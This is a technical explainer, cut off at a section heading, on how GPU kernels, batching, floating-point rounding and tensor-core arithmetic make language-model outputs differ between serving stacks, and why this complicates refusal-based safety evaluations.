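# Do optimised GPU kernels change what a language model says, and does it matter for safety?

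## What a GPU kernel is and why two kernels can disagree

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computing for large language models. Producing a single word takes hundreds of kernel runs. Most operations have several kernels that compute the same formula but round their results slightly differently. Occasionally the difference is large enough to change a word in the model's output.

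Developers often test a model for safety on one combination of software and hardware and serve it to the public on another. The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, are the same in both places, but a model that behaved safely on a plain reference implementation, such as the Hugging Face transformers library, may behave differently on faster software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) call this possible mismatch a "deployment gap" in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. Kadadekar (2026) raises a narrower version of the problem in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. Evaluators check whether a model refuses a request sent on its own, and take the result as evidence of how the model will behave on a busy server, where the chip processes many requests together.

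### How a model produces text

NVIDIA's programming guide defines a kernel as a function that many threads execute in parallel. This parallelism makes GPUs fast, but it also means someone has to decide how to divide a long sum among the threads and in what order to combine the parts.

Users seldom make that decision. They install an inference engine, which Pape and colleagues define as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions. They counted 200 such engines as of January 2026, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The serving stack consists of the engine, its version and settings, the kernels it selects, the number formats and the hardware. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes how vLLM chooses between two kernels for the same layer of a model, based on the hardware and some rules of thumb. One kernel comes from CUTLASS,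 a library of matrix routines, and the other is written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. An operator who moves to a newer GPU may therefore change kernels without changing any settings.

The engine processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in an area of memory called the KV cache. During decode, it writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. Kernels multiply large matrices during prefill and thin ones during decode, so the fastest kernel for one phase is often a poor choice for the other.

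At each decode step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the engine always picks the token with the highest score. Many chat services instead pick a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Researchers who compare stacks usually prefer greedy decoding because it removes this randomness, so if the prompt and weights are also fixed, any change in the output must come from the stack.

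Engines also process several requests at once, which is called batching. Batching is efficient because most of the time in a decode step goes into fetching the weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many requests. The batch changes as requests arrive and finish. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may run alongside different requests on different occasions, and that kernels change how they divide their sums depending on the size of the batch.

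### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

This can affect the output only because computers don't add numbers exactly. They store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the digits. The more bits a format has for the fraction, the smaller the spacing, which is the gap between neighbouring numbers it can represent. The spacing doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two.

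| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing just above 256 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16, take half the memory of FP32. Bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps the range of FP32 but has less precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the loss of precision with the number 1.00012. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and bfloat16 both round it to 1.

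When the exact result of an addition falls between two representable numbers, the usual rule is to round to the nearer one and, in a tie, to the one whose last bit is 0. Take the numbers 256, 1 and 1, and round to bfloat16 after each step. Above 256 the format can represent 258 but not 257. So 256 + 1 gives 257, a tie, which rounds back to 256, and adding the second 1 has the same effect:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

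256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the second line, the two small numbers are added first, and their sum is large enough not to be lost to rounding. Both lines follow the rounding rule at every step, so neither contains a mistake. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the additions. Two kernels that divide the same sum differently can therefore get different results, because dividing it differently amounts to placing the brackets differently.

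Real kernels are more accurate than this example. According to the documentation for PyTorch, the software library many engines build on, matrix multiplications in 16-bit formats typically keep their running totals in FP32, although some GPUs allow a few truncations along the way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes this as common practice in attention kernels too. With an FP32 total, both lines above give 258. The same error occurs in FP32 only when the total is much larger relative to the number being added. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 has no effect.

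The errors are then much smaller, but they can grow when a kernel rounds its finished total to 16 bits, as it usually does before the next kernel reads it. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, and the midpoint between them is 1.00390625. An FP32 total exactly on the midpoint rounds down to 1, while a total one FP32 spacing higher rounds up to 1.0078125. Rounding has then multiplied a difference of about 0.00000012 by 65,536. Most totals are not near a midpoint, and for them the final rounding erases the difference. But a model computes many totals per token, and for some of them the two kernels' results will fall on opposite sides of a midpoint. When Pape and colleagues compared engines layer by layer, they found that small discrepancies built up across layers until the top-scoring token changed, with no single layer responsible.

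Keeping everything in FP32 shows how much of the problem 16-bit rounding causes. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran matrix multiplications in FP32 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using NVIDIA's own kernels. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale, which is four orders of magnitude below the rounding noise of bfloat16.

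### Three comparisons

People who ask whether kernels are "deterministic" may have any of three experiments in mind, and the answers differ.

Most kernels that generate text give the same result every time they run on the same input, a property called run-to-run determinism. A popular explanation for varying outputs is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the sum each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He published by Thinking Machines, shows that this is mostly wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times gave the same bits each time. Some kernels do let each thread add its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, but the kernels that generate text rarely need to. Pape and colleagues found an exception in the engine LMDeploy, where the choice between two tokens with exactly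 equal scores depended on the timing of its threads.

Run-to-run determinism does not guarantee identical results on different GPUs. NVIDIA treats agreement across GPUs as a separate, stricter level of determinism. A user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes documentation for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's main matrix library, that guarantees identical bits only when the toolkit version, GPU architecture and number of processor cores are the same.

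A second experiment keeps the request and changes the batch around it. Mathematically, each row of a matrix multiplication is independent of the others. He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The test was a harsh one, with products of up to a million that largely cancel, so the size of the gap says little about ordinary models. What matters is that the gap is the same on every run. The operation is run-to-run deterministic but lacks batch invariance, because with few rows the library splits each sum across more cores to keep them busy. (It may even switch to another kernel; the program that calls the library sees no difference.)

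This looks random to the user of a shared server, who has no control over the load. In the essay's demonstration, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

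The third experiment holds the input and the batch fixed and swaps the kernel. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, did this inside vLLM with the CUTLASS and Triton kernels for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Each kernel reproduced its own output bit for bit after a restart, but in runs of 8, 16 and 64, none of the texts matched between the two kernels. Different kernels can also agree. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) reports identical greedy output from three kernels in a small check on another model. Such a match does not guarantee agreement on another prompt or input size. According to PyTorch's *numerical accuracy* page, mathematically identical computations may still differ in their bits, and results may also change between releases and platforms.

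Repeating a test therefore does little to reassure a safety evaluator. A stack can return a bit-identical refusal a hundred times in a row and still give a different answer in a larger batch or with another kernel.

### Three causes of a changed output

Rounding in correct kernels is only one reason two stacks may produce different text, and often not the most important one. Rounding does not inherently push the output in a particular direction. After removing other causes, Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered benchmark scores.

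Changing the number format, unlike switching kernels, slightly changes the model itself. Operators often store weights or activations (the intermediate values of the calculation) in fewer bits to save memory and time. This is called quantisation. If the new format has steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.34 for every prompt, whichever kernel does the multiplication. Two kernels can still disagree when they use the same quantised format. Both kernels in Chen's experiment worked with 8-bit integers, and they disagreed because each handled the format differently. In refusal tests on small models, Kadadekar judges that quantisation has much larger effects than batching.

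The remaining cause is a fault or a hidden setting in the serving software. A faulty kernel computes the wrong thing, for example by reading the wrong part of memory. A hidden setting can change the output even when the arithmetic is correct. Pape and colleagues found that the engine Ollama made repeated words less likely by default. Switching this off raised one reasoning model's score on grade-school mathematics by 11.67 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when a test ran past midnight. This made GPUs appear to diverge by up to 37.6% in runs that spanned two calendar days, when they would otherwise have shown no divergence.

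Causes can also overlap. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a multiplication that the user believes is in FP32 may run in TF32, a format with only 10 fraction bits, unless somebody turns TF32 off. This is both a hidden setting and a change of format. An evaluator who sees only two different texts cannot tell which cause made them differ, and so cannot tell which remedy applies. A wrong default takes one line of code to correct, but rounding differences come with the fast kernels.

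### From a changed token to a changed refusal

Most rounding differences do not change the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that they typically span a few gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers, which is usually too small to change which token scores highest. The outcome depends on the logit margin, the difference between the two highest scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit lead of "know" fell from about 0.125 to just below zero. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in a score of that size is enough to erase such a lead.

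After a token flip, the change spreads because each later token depends on all the text before it, and the two stacks are now continuing different texts. The new text may say the same thing in other words or reach a different conclusion. Longer answers give more chances for a flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, often had very small gaps between the top two tokens.

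A refusal test measures only the end result of this process. The evaluator sends the model harmful requests, often including jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around its refusals. A person or a program then labels each response, in the simplest case as refusal or compliance. Two stacks may write different refusals to every prompt and still get identical labels. The labels can also be wrong. Kadadekar examined 63 responses whose automatic labels had changed with the batch and found that the model's behaviour had really changed in only 17. In many of the others, the model had just phrased its refusal differently. The same protocol includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as controls, because an unstable stack will change some answers of every kind, and the controls are needed to show whether refusals change more than other answers.

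The usual summary of such a test, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, can miss real changes. Suppose a second stack answers five harmful requests that the first one refused, and refuses five others that the first one answered. The refusal rate is the same on both stacks, despite ten label flips. Finding those flips requires comparing the two stacks' responses to each prompt.

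## Where optimised kernels change the arithmetic

Most rounding differences between correct kernels begin in a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. Thinking Machines counts normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention as the three kinds of reduction in a forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into scores for the next token. The remaining operations treat each number separately, so they have no order of addition to change. Fast kernels can also differ from plain ones by rounding fewer intermediate results, or by computing functions such as the exponential differently.

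### Tiling and split-K

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often several thousand. A fast kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's processor cores. That core moves along the shared dimension of the two matrices, which programmers call K, and adds up all the products for each number in its tile.

This is efficient as long as there are enough tiles. Thinking Machines gives the example of an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers with tiles of 128 by 128. That makes 64 tiles, but an NVIDIA A100 has 108 cores, so 44 would be idle. The shortage is usually worse during decode, when the output has only one row per request. Engineers then divide K as well. In a split-K kernel, several cores each add up part of the products for the same tile, and a final step adds the partial sums. With K = 4,096 and four splits, the kernel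 adds the same products as an unsplit kernel, but groups them into four running totals of 1,024 products each instead of one total of 4,096.

The shape of the input matrices determines whether a library uses split-K and how many splits it makes, according to *LLM-42*. One dimension is the number of tokens in the batch, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in yours. Batch size also affects the choice of instruction. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication, work on blocks of fixed sizes, and instructions for different sizes may add numbers in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the library switches to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually avoid tensor cores.

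Most matrix kernels treat all rows of a batch alike, so a request's position in the batch doesn't affect its result if the batch size stays the same. An exception is a variant called stream-K, which balances the load by dividing K differently for different tiles, so a row's result can depend on its position in the batch.

The GPU model and software version determine which kernel runs. Some libraries choose by built-in rules. Others use autotuning, timing several candidates on the local machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and all three GPUs got the same configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the fastest configuration for one shape in nine, because timing noise altered the ranking of candidates with nearly equal speeds. A stack that autotunes at start-up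 could therefore change its arithmetic after a restart, even without any updates.

Normalisation has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides a token's activations by their root mean square, which requires adding up thousands of squares. Each core can handle whole tokens when the batch is large, but when it is small, a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy. *LLM-42* lists the default RMSNorm kernels in vLLM and SGLang as not batch-invariant.

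### Splitting the stored context

Attention is how a model uses earlier text when it processes a token. The model compares the current token's query vector with a key vector for every earlier token, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their value vectors. The KV cache stores the keys and values. During decode, each request has one new query to compare with the whole cache. Unless the batch is large, this gives the GPU too few separate jobs, so kernels divide the cache among several cores and merge the results. This technique is called split-KV or FlashDecoding.

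*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes code that shows how the arithmetic depends on batch size. For long contexts, the program divides a target of 528 blocks of work by eight times the number of requests, and rounds up. Eight requests give nine splits per context, and sixteen give five. The server may therefore sum a user's context in nine pieces at one moment and five the next, depending on how many other people are using it. The paper studies kernels written by language-model agents. Of 83 released kernels for which the batch was relevant, 19 gave results that changed with it. The usual test checks whether a kernel's output matches a reference within some tolerance, and a kernel can pass it even if its results depend on the batch.

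Caching can also change the sum. Engines often keep the keys and values of a prompt they have already processed, or process a long prompt in several chunks. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and the text has 128. Processed together, the tokens fill four blocks. But if 80 tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. Thinking Machines, which gives this example, says vLLM's Triton attention kernel worked this way. If an evaluator sends the same prompt twice, the rounding may therefore differ the second time, because part of the prompt now comes from the cache.

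### The running softmax

Attention is harder to split than an ordinary sum, because the weight of each token depends on the scores of all the others. For one query, let s_j be the score of the j-th token and v_j its value vector. The output is

o = Σ e^(s_j − m) v_j / Σ e^(s_j − m)

where m is the largest score. The function that turns scores into weights in this way is called softmax. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and it has no effect on the exact answer because it cancels between the top and the bottom.

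A plain implementation first computes every score and stores them all in a table. For a text of 8,192 tokens that table takes 134 MB for each attention head, and a layer may have 32 heads, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates. *FlashAttention* (2022) showed how a single kernel could avoid storing the table by reading the keys and values in blocks. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of exponentials, ℓ, along with a running output. In the later version of Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, the running output O is the weighted sum of values before any division. For each new block, the kernel updates all three:

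m′ = max(m, largest s_j in the block)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

The sums run over the new block only. The factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old totals whenever a larger score turns up. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ. (Dao's printed formula for O divides by the rescaling factor where it should multiply, as the line's own right-hand side shows.)

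This example uses four tokens in two blocks, and each token's value is a single number. The tokens in the first block have scores 1 and 2 and values 10 and 20. Those in the second have scores 3 and 1 and values 30 and 40.

After block 1: m = 2, ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.3679, O = 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.6788

Rescaling factor for block 2: e^(2 − 3) = 0.3679

After block 2: m = 3, ℓ = 0.3679 × 1.3679 + 1 + e⁻² = 1.6386

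O = 0.3679 × 23.6788 + 30 + 40e⁻² = 44.1244

Output: 44.1244 / 1.6386 = 26.93

A plain softmax over all four scores also gives 26.93, but the intermediate steps differ. For the first token, the plain version computes the weight e⁻² in one step, while the running version computes e⁻¹ and later multiplies it by another e⁻¹. If both rounded every step to bfloat16, the plain version would get 0.1357 and the running version 0.1348, which are adjacent values in that format. FlashAttention kernels keep these quantities in FP32, where the gap is far smaller, but each rescaling still adds a rounding step.

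The number of rescalings depends on the block size and on where the high scores occur in the text. Block sizes differ between kernels for different GPUs and between library versions. Split-KV adds another round of rescaling at the end, when the kernel merges parts with different maxima.

Newer hardware has changed how kernels compute exponentials. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) reports that each core on NVIDIA's B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. FlashAttention-4, the version for that generation, therefore computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials in each row with a cubic polynomial on other hardware units. It also skips most rescalings. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains that the kernel keeps an old maximum until the new one exceeds it by more than a set threshold. The formula still holds because the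 old maximum cancels in the final division, but the rounding is different. Moving a model to a B200 and installing the matching attention library therefore changes both the order of the sums and the way the GPU computes exponentials, even if the weights and number format stay the same.

### Fused operations

A plain implementation tends to run one kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its result back, usually in 16 bits. A fused kernel performs several operations in a row and keeps the intermediate results on the chip, often in FP32. Fusion is meant to save trips to memory, but it also reduces how often intermediate results are rounded.

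Suppose one operation squares 1.0078125 and the next subtracts 1.015625. The exact square is 1.01568603515625. Separate bfloat16 kernels store it as 1.015625, so the subtraction gives 0. A fused kernel that holds the square in FP32 gives the exact answer, about 0.000061.

Which operations are fused depends on the engine, its compiler and its settings, so a software update can change the rounding even if the GPU and batch stay the same. SGLang, for instance, has two versions of RMSNorm, one made of separate operations and one fused into a single kernel. *LLM-42* measured the unfused version as up to seven times slower, partly because of the extra operations. Fusion is also one reason an engine's results may differ slightly from those of Hugging Face transformers, even when both process a single request on the same GPU.

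### Inside the tensor cores

The differences so far come from software, but tensor cores introduce one in hardware. Programmers cannot see it in the code, because NVIDIA does not document how the cores add numbers. Researchers have worked this out by giving the cores specially constructed numbers and checking the last bits of the results.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) models the tensor cores of eleven GPUs. A tensor core first multiplies several pairs of numbers. It then aligns the products with the largest of them and cuts off any digits beyond a fixed number of binary places. Finally, it adds what remains to the running total and cuts the result to FP32. Ordinary FP32 addition rounds to the nearest number after every step, while a tensor core rounds much less often and always discards the excess digits.

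| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products added at once | 16-bit inputs: binary places kept | 8-bit floating-point inputs: binary places kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 13, or 25 with another instruction |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

The extra places can change the answer. Suppose a GPU adds one product equal to 1 and four products equal to 2⁻²⁵. An A100 keeps 24 places, so it discards all four small products and returns 1. An H100 keeps 25 places and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, the next number after 1 in FP32. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis found a case where the result depended on which factors gave a product. They added two products of 2⁻²³ to a product of 2.25. The V100 kept the small products when 2.25 was 1.5 × 1.5 but discarded them when it was 1 × 2.25.

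Matrix multiplication with 8-bit floating-point inputs can keep its running totals at much lower precision than the FP32 given in many descriptions of 16-bit multiplication. On an H100, the dedicated 8-bit instruction keeps 13 binary places, so a product smaller than about 0.00012 is lost when added to a total of 1. An older instruction on the same chip converts the inputs to FP16 first and keeps 25 places. Two kernels for the same 8-bit multiplication can therefore have very different internal precision on one GPU.

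These quirks are repeatable. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduced tensor-core multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices bit for bit on an ordinary processor, once they knew which GPU had run them. They tested three GPU generations and, like Khattak and Mikaitis, found that the L40S's generation behaves like the A100's. However, an example in their introduction, where an L40S and an A100 give different results for the same FP16 sum, appears to conflict with this finding. AMD's matrix units needed separate models, which *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) supplies for three generations of AMD chips.

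### Atomic additions and ties

Everything described so far gives the same bits when the same kernel runs on the same inputs. Atomic additions can give different bits from run to run, because each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which cores finish can vary.

Sources disagree slightly about how common atomic additions are in practice. Cooper and colleagues describe them as the classic way to combine the parts in split-K. Thinking Machines and *LLM-42* both say that the kernels in a forward pass don't use them, because libraries now add the partial sums in a fixed order with very little loss of performance. Bao and colleagues call them uncommon. An operator can check a particular stack by running exactly the same batch many times and comparing the outputs. In training, a widely used kernel for the backward pass of attention does rely on atomic additions.

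The implementation can also affect the last step, choosing the token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, but two tokens may tie. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two tokens with close scores will quite often get the same stored value. The sampling code, rather than the model, then breaks the tie, for example by taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, and another engine or version may follow a different rule. In the LMDeploy case, the choice depended on thread timing.

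### A different result may be a better one

The standard error bounds for floating-point sums apply to the plain implementation as well as to optimised kernels, so a difference between their results doesn't mean the kernel is wrong.

Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32 and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16. An addition gives the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u. A term that passes through d additions on its way to the final total picks up d such factors, which together change it by at most about d × u of its own size. If no term passes through more than d additions, then for the terms x₁ to xₙ

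error ≤ d × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

to a close approximation, provided d × u is small. When a program adds the terms one after another, the first term passes through n − 1 additions, so d = n − 1. In a balanced tree, which adds the terms in pairs, then the pairs in pairs and so on, d is only log₂ n, rounded up. Split-K falls in between.

| Order of adding 4,096 terms in FP32 | Additions on the longest path | Bound, relative to the sum of absolute values |
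|---|---|---|
| One running total | 4,095 | 0.00024 |
| Four running totals, then combined in turn | 1,026 | 0.000061 |
| Balanced tree | 12 | 0.0000007 |

The simple loop, which most people would write first, has the largest error bound of the three. Splitting the sum into four parts for speed also cuts that bound to a quarter. If you add 4,096 ones in a loop and round to bfloat16 after each addition, the total stops growing at 256. A tree gives exactly 4,096, and so does a split into 16 parts, because each part only has to reach 256.

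Actual errors are usually much smaller than these bounds because some roundings go up and others down. Tensor cores always cut digits off, so their errors cancel less well, and u is twice as large for them. The bounds also depend on the sum of the terms' absolute values. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, an error that is small relative to that sum can still be large relative to the answer, whatever order the terms are added in.

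In measurements of attention, optimised kernels are sometimes more accurate than standard ones and sometimes less. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) compares two generations of the fused kernel with a standard implementation, measuring their errors against a calculation in FP64, a 64-bit format. The inputs were random numbers with a few large outliers, like those in real models. In FP16, the standard implementation had a typical error of 0.00032, about 1.7 times the 0.00019 of both fused kernels. *FlashAttention-3* attributes the difference to the fused kernels keeping the softmax in FP32.

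By contrast, in *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) found that FlashAttention deviated from FP64 results about ten times as much as ordinary attention did, with both in bfloat16. They measured the largest error in the output, whereas the other test used an average. They also wrote their own version of the algorithm to vary the precision of each step. The deviation grew with the length of the text and shrank with larger blocks, which is consistent with their explanation that the rescaling steps cause it. Their version may have rounded the running output to bfloat16 after every block, in which case each rescaling would add far more error than in a kernel that holds the output in FP32. That would reconcile the two results, but it is uncertain because they checked their version against the original kernel.

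*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) analyses two methods for correcting tensor-core errors and shows that the one designed to give up speed for accuracy can be less accurate than the other.

An auditor who finds a difference between an optimised kernel and the reference implementation therefore knows only that the two disagree. To find out which is closer to the true value, the auditor needs a third calculation in higher precision. That calculation shows only which kernel is more numerically accurate, and a model may still refuse a request on the less accurate kernel and answer it on the more accurate one.

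### Why the same request gives different answers

The essay by He and Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation users see at temperature 0 to changes in batch size, not to random thread order. If that is right, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers every time.

The best evidence comes from He's rerun of the Feynman prompt with batch-invariant kernels, which have drawbacks of their own. All 1,000 responses were the same. This result alone would not rule out random thread order as the cause of the earlier differences, because a kernel with a fixed order of addition also has no race between threads. But the repeated matrix multiplications gave identical bits with ordinary kernels, even though all the threads ran at once. Together, the two findings make a good case that batch size was the cause.

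*LLM-42* ran a test with more prompts, sending 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again at six per second. In most of the cases it examined, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, they usually had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

Still, the essay's claim about "nearly all" public services goes beyond what He measured, which was one prompt on one model in a server he ran himself. The explanation also leaves out several causes:

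- **Hardware and software.** The essay sets these aside. A provider that sends some requests to A100s and others to H100s, or updates the engine between two requests, can change the result at any batch size.
- **Several GPUs.** Large models are often spread over a group of GPUs that have to add up their partial results. The essay does not cover these sums. According to *LLM-42*, one common method, the ring-based all-reduce, depends on both the size of the batch and the request's position in it.
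- **Thread timing.** Atomic additions and timing-dependent ties are rare, but where they occur, results vary even if the batch never changes.
- **A different model or prompt.** A change in the number format, a hidden setting or a date in the prompt template has nothing to do with batching.

If changes in batch size cause the variation, someone who runs one request at a time on their own GPU, with the same software and an empty cache, should get the same text from the same prompt every time. If the text still varies, batch size is not the reason. An evaluator who compares a test stack with a production stack cannot attribute the whole difference to batching, because the two probably also differ in their GPUs and kernels.

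### When a token flips

Whatever the source of a numerical difference, it reaches the text only by changing which token wins. Suppose kernel A gives the winning token a logit of z₁ and some rival a logit of z₂, so that the winner leads by g = z₁ − z₂. On kernel B, the two logits change by e₁ and e₂. The lead becomes

g + e₁ − e₂

and the rival wins if e₂ − e₁ > g. In words, the change in the difference between the two logits has to go against the winner and exceed its lead. A shift that affects both logits equally does nothing. If no logit changes by more than E, the lead can shrink by at most 2E, so a logit margin above 2E makes a flip impossible. The rival is usually the second-placed token, though a lower one can win if its logit rises enough. Experiments that swap a single kernel test how closely flips follow the margin in practice.

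The condition applies to the numbers the sampler compares, after any final rounding. For example, two kernels might compute logits for the same two tokens and store them in bfloat16. The logits fall near two adjacent bfloat16 values, 12.4375 and 12.5, whose midpoint is 12.46875.

| | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| First token, computed | 12.48 | 12.48 |
| First token, stored | 12.5 | 12.5 |
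| Second token, computed | 12.46 | 12.47 |
| Second token, stored | 12.4375 | 12.5 |
| Margin before storing | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Margin after storing | 0.0625 | 0 |

Before storage, the second token's logit is 12.46 with kernel A and 12.47 with kernel B. That rise of 0.01 is half of what it would need to catch up, so the first token's logit is still higher with both kernels. But 12.46 and 12.47 lie on opposite sides of the rounding midpoint, so the second token's stored logit rises by 0.0625, which was the first token's stored lead with kernel A. The two stored logits are therefore equal with kernel B. If the sampler breaks ties by choosing the lower token number, the output changes if the second token has the lower number and stays the same if the first token does.

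A third kernel might compute 12.46 for the first token and 12.47 for the second. The difference would then have changed by 0.03, more than the original margin of 0.02, so the second token would win under any tie-breaking rule. With kernel B, storing the logits in FP32 from the start would have kept the first token ahead. Converting them to FP32 after storing them in bfloat16 would not help, because both numbers are already 12.5.

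## Experiments that swap a single kernel

A numerical difference changes a token only if it is larger than the logit margin. Measuring how often that happens requires changing one kernel while keeping the rest of the serving stack fixed, and few researchers have done this. The most detailed attempt is Chen's *The Integer Alibi*, a preprint from August 2026.

### Two INT8 kernels in one engine

Chen ran two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, in one build of vLLM on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Both models used 8-bit integers (INT8) for weights and activations. The only intended difference between runs was an environment variable that selected vLLM's CUTLASS or Triton kernel for multiplying these integers. The models continued passages from Wikipedia under greedy decoding.

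| Comparison | Model | Tokens per continuation | Identical continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel against itself after a restart | 1.7B | 64 | 8 of 8 |
| CUTLASS against Triton | 1.7B | 64 | 0 of 8 |
| CUTLASS against Triton | 1.7B | 256 | 0 of 64 |
| CUTLASS against Triton | 8B | 64 | 0 of 16 |

Chen repeated only the eight-prompt runs at 1.7B, so run-to-run determinism at 8B is an assumption. SGLang produced a third set of texts, which matched neither kernel's output.

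### Ruling out the sum

INT8 allows a control that floating-point formats do not. The format stores each number as a whole number from −128 to 127, together with a scale. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the integer 34 stands for 0.34. For each output, the kernel computes

y = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_K w_K) × s_a × s_w

and rounds the result to bfloat16. Here the a's and w's are the integers for the activations and weights, s_a is the scale of the token's activations, and s_w is the scale of the weights for that output.

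The sum in brackets is exact. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the 32-bit integer that holds it. No product in these models can exceed 128 × 127 = 16,256, so a sum of up to 132,104 terms cannot overflow, and the longest sum has 12,288. Tiling and split-K therefore cannot change the total. The kernel then converts the total to FP32, which represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. The largest total Chen recorded was 2,374,517, so this conversion is also exact.

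Given the same inputs, both kernels therefore reach the scaling step with the same number. Any difference must come from the two multiplications or the final rounding. One kernel might multiply the total by s_a and then by s_w, while another multiplies the two scales together first. Suppose the total is 21 and the scales are 0.457 and 0.891. If the hardware keeps three digits after the first multiplication and two after the second, the two orders give

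21 × 0.457 = 9.597 → 9.60, then 9.60 × 0.891 = 8.5536 → 8.6

0.457 × 0.891 = 0.407187 → 0.407, then 0.407 × 21 = 8.547 → 8.5

Real kernels keep about seven digits between the steps, so their results land on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint far less often.

To measure how often the two kernels' outputs differ, Chen recorded the integers that reached each linear layer (a multiplication by a fixed matrix of weights) while the models read 512 tokens. Chen then gave the same integers to both kernels. With the models' real scales, the outputs differed in 188 of the smaller model's 196 layers and 242 of the larger model's 252. Within a layer, about five outputs in a million differed, and no difference in any of the 448 layers exceeded one bfloat16 spacing.

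That is still about three numbers per token. The smaller model's linear layers compute 573,440 numbers for each token, one per weight scale, and five millionths of that is 2.9. Each of those three numbers then feeds into later layers, where it can affect many others.

This argument applies only to kernels that add integers. In *Realizing Native INT8 Compute for Diffusion Transformers on Consumer GPUs*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that a production INT8 path for image generators converts its integers back to bfloat16 before multiplying them. The order of addition then matters again, even though the model is labelled INT8.

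### Scales that are powers of two

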